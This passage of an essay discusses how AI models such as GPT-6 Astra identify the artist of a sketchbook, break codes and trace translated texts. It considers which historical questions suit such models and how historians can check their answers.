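Humphries could confirm the model's answer because the diary of the person who drew the sketches had survived. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) sets out what makes a historical problem suitable for current models. Experts should already have identified the problem, and the necessary data should be online. It should suit the models' strengths, such as working across many languages or specialist fields, and it helps if the models can write code to solve it. Most importantly, someone should be able to clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. Breen thinks this is a key reason models have advanced so much faster in mathematics than in the humanities.

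Breen names three kinds of question that fit. One is codebreaking, because a wrong solution normally produces gibberish. Another is tracing texts through translations and adaptations. Using GPT-6 Astra, he identified a French alchemical text as the source of a passage that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin. Anyone who reads both languages can compare the two texts. Breen says only that the identification seems to be new.

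The third kind connects findings from separate specialist fields. The sketchbook is an example, since the model linked a fur trader's diary to a footnote in a thesis. But it also shows that Breen's requirement for digitised data is a little too strict, because the decisive evidence was on microfilm and the model needed only an online reference to it.

It can be unclear how a model reached a solution, even when the solution is clearly right. GPT-6 Astra broke a German army message of 10 July 1941 that had resisted earlier attempts. Frode Weierud, who researches the history of codebreaking, thinks the model had found an announcement on his website about newly found radio messages in the German federal archives. The model gave correct references for two files that were not on the site, and mentioned a private collection that Weierud could not identify. He could not tell whether it had found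 the files in the archives' digitised collections or elsewhere. A reader can judge whether the decrypted text makes sense without knowing this, but a historian who wants to cite the files needs to know where they came from.

Negative answers are harder to test. Breen asked GPT-6 Astra about a supposedly coded book that the Elizabethan scholar John Dee believed angels had dictated through his associate Edward Kelley. The model concluded that the book was almost entirely nonsense syllables, not code. It also compared the repetition in the text with evidence from Dee's diary, and concluded that Kelley had become lazier after a particular date. Breen finds the verdict plausible. A readable decryption would prove it wrong, but failing to find one can't prove it right. The diary was also a weaker check than Chabot's, because the model could look for a pattern that fitted evidence it already had.

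### Is this what historians do?

Some historians objected that identifying the artist was not representative of their work. Others pointed out that a person could have done it. Humphries agreed with the second point in an interview with Business Insider, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者* (2026). But the sources mentioned hundreds of names that would each need checking, and he doubted that anyone would spend years on it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, celebrated the identification as the solution to a major historical mystery. Humphries, who does not use the technology to write, was more cautious. He said that it has limits and that he is more conflicted about it than people imagine.

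In his second article, Humphries argues that the museum's investigation answers the objection. A professional historian had worked on the same question as part of his job and followed a similar process, so the task is typical of at least one kind of historical work. Humphries also compares the critics to mathematicians who dismissed the first problems AI solved as unlike the ones professionals studied, before AI moved on to harder ones. He accepts that the same may not happen in the humanities.

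Humphries is right that curators, archivists and many historians do this kind of work, and that interpretations often depend on it. A historian can't use the sketches as evidence of what a French visitor noticed without knowing that a French visitor drew them. But Zettek's investigation doesn't show how much of historians' work consists of answering questions with one correct answer. The comparison with mathematics is least convincing on this point, because mathematicians can check a proof with software, and no similar program exists for checking an account of why the fur trade declined.

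### Sixty-five attributions a day

An agent that took 22 minutes over each question could identify 65 artists a day. If a historian needed two days to obtain and read the evidence for each one, it would take 130 historians to keep up. In this successful case, the museum's staff had worked on the question for up to two years before they had a name. They were presumably also doing other work, so comparing two years with 22 minutes exaggerates the difference in labour, but the difference is still enormous.

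Speed can also make checking easier. A person might have had to investigate hundreds of travellers, but the model left Humphries with one diary to read. Checking becomes harder when agents produce many such answers or name no document that could confirm them. Checking a random sample would show roughly how many answers were wrong, but not which catalogue entries a library should change. A Yale librarian welcomed the identification of Chabot, but by late November the university had not acted on it. If libraries start receiving dozens of attributions a day, they could begin with those that name a specific, unread document to check.

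Many interpretations give no reason to expect a document that would settle them. Suppose an agent argues that Chabot made the journey to gather commercial intelligence, not out of curiosity. His diary shows that he drew the sketches, but it may never show why he went. It describes life in Canada in detail, and the papers kept with it contain information about the North West Company, a major fur-trading business. A curious traveller might have collected the same information, so finding it barely changes the odds between the two explanations.

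Before anyone opens the remaining letters, a historian could still ask the agent what it would expect to find in them under each explanation. A letter from an employer asking for fur prices would support the commercial motive. If no such letter turned up, historians would still disagree, because Chabot might have received his instructions in person or thrown the letter away.
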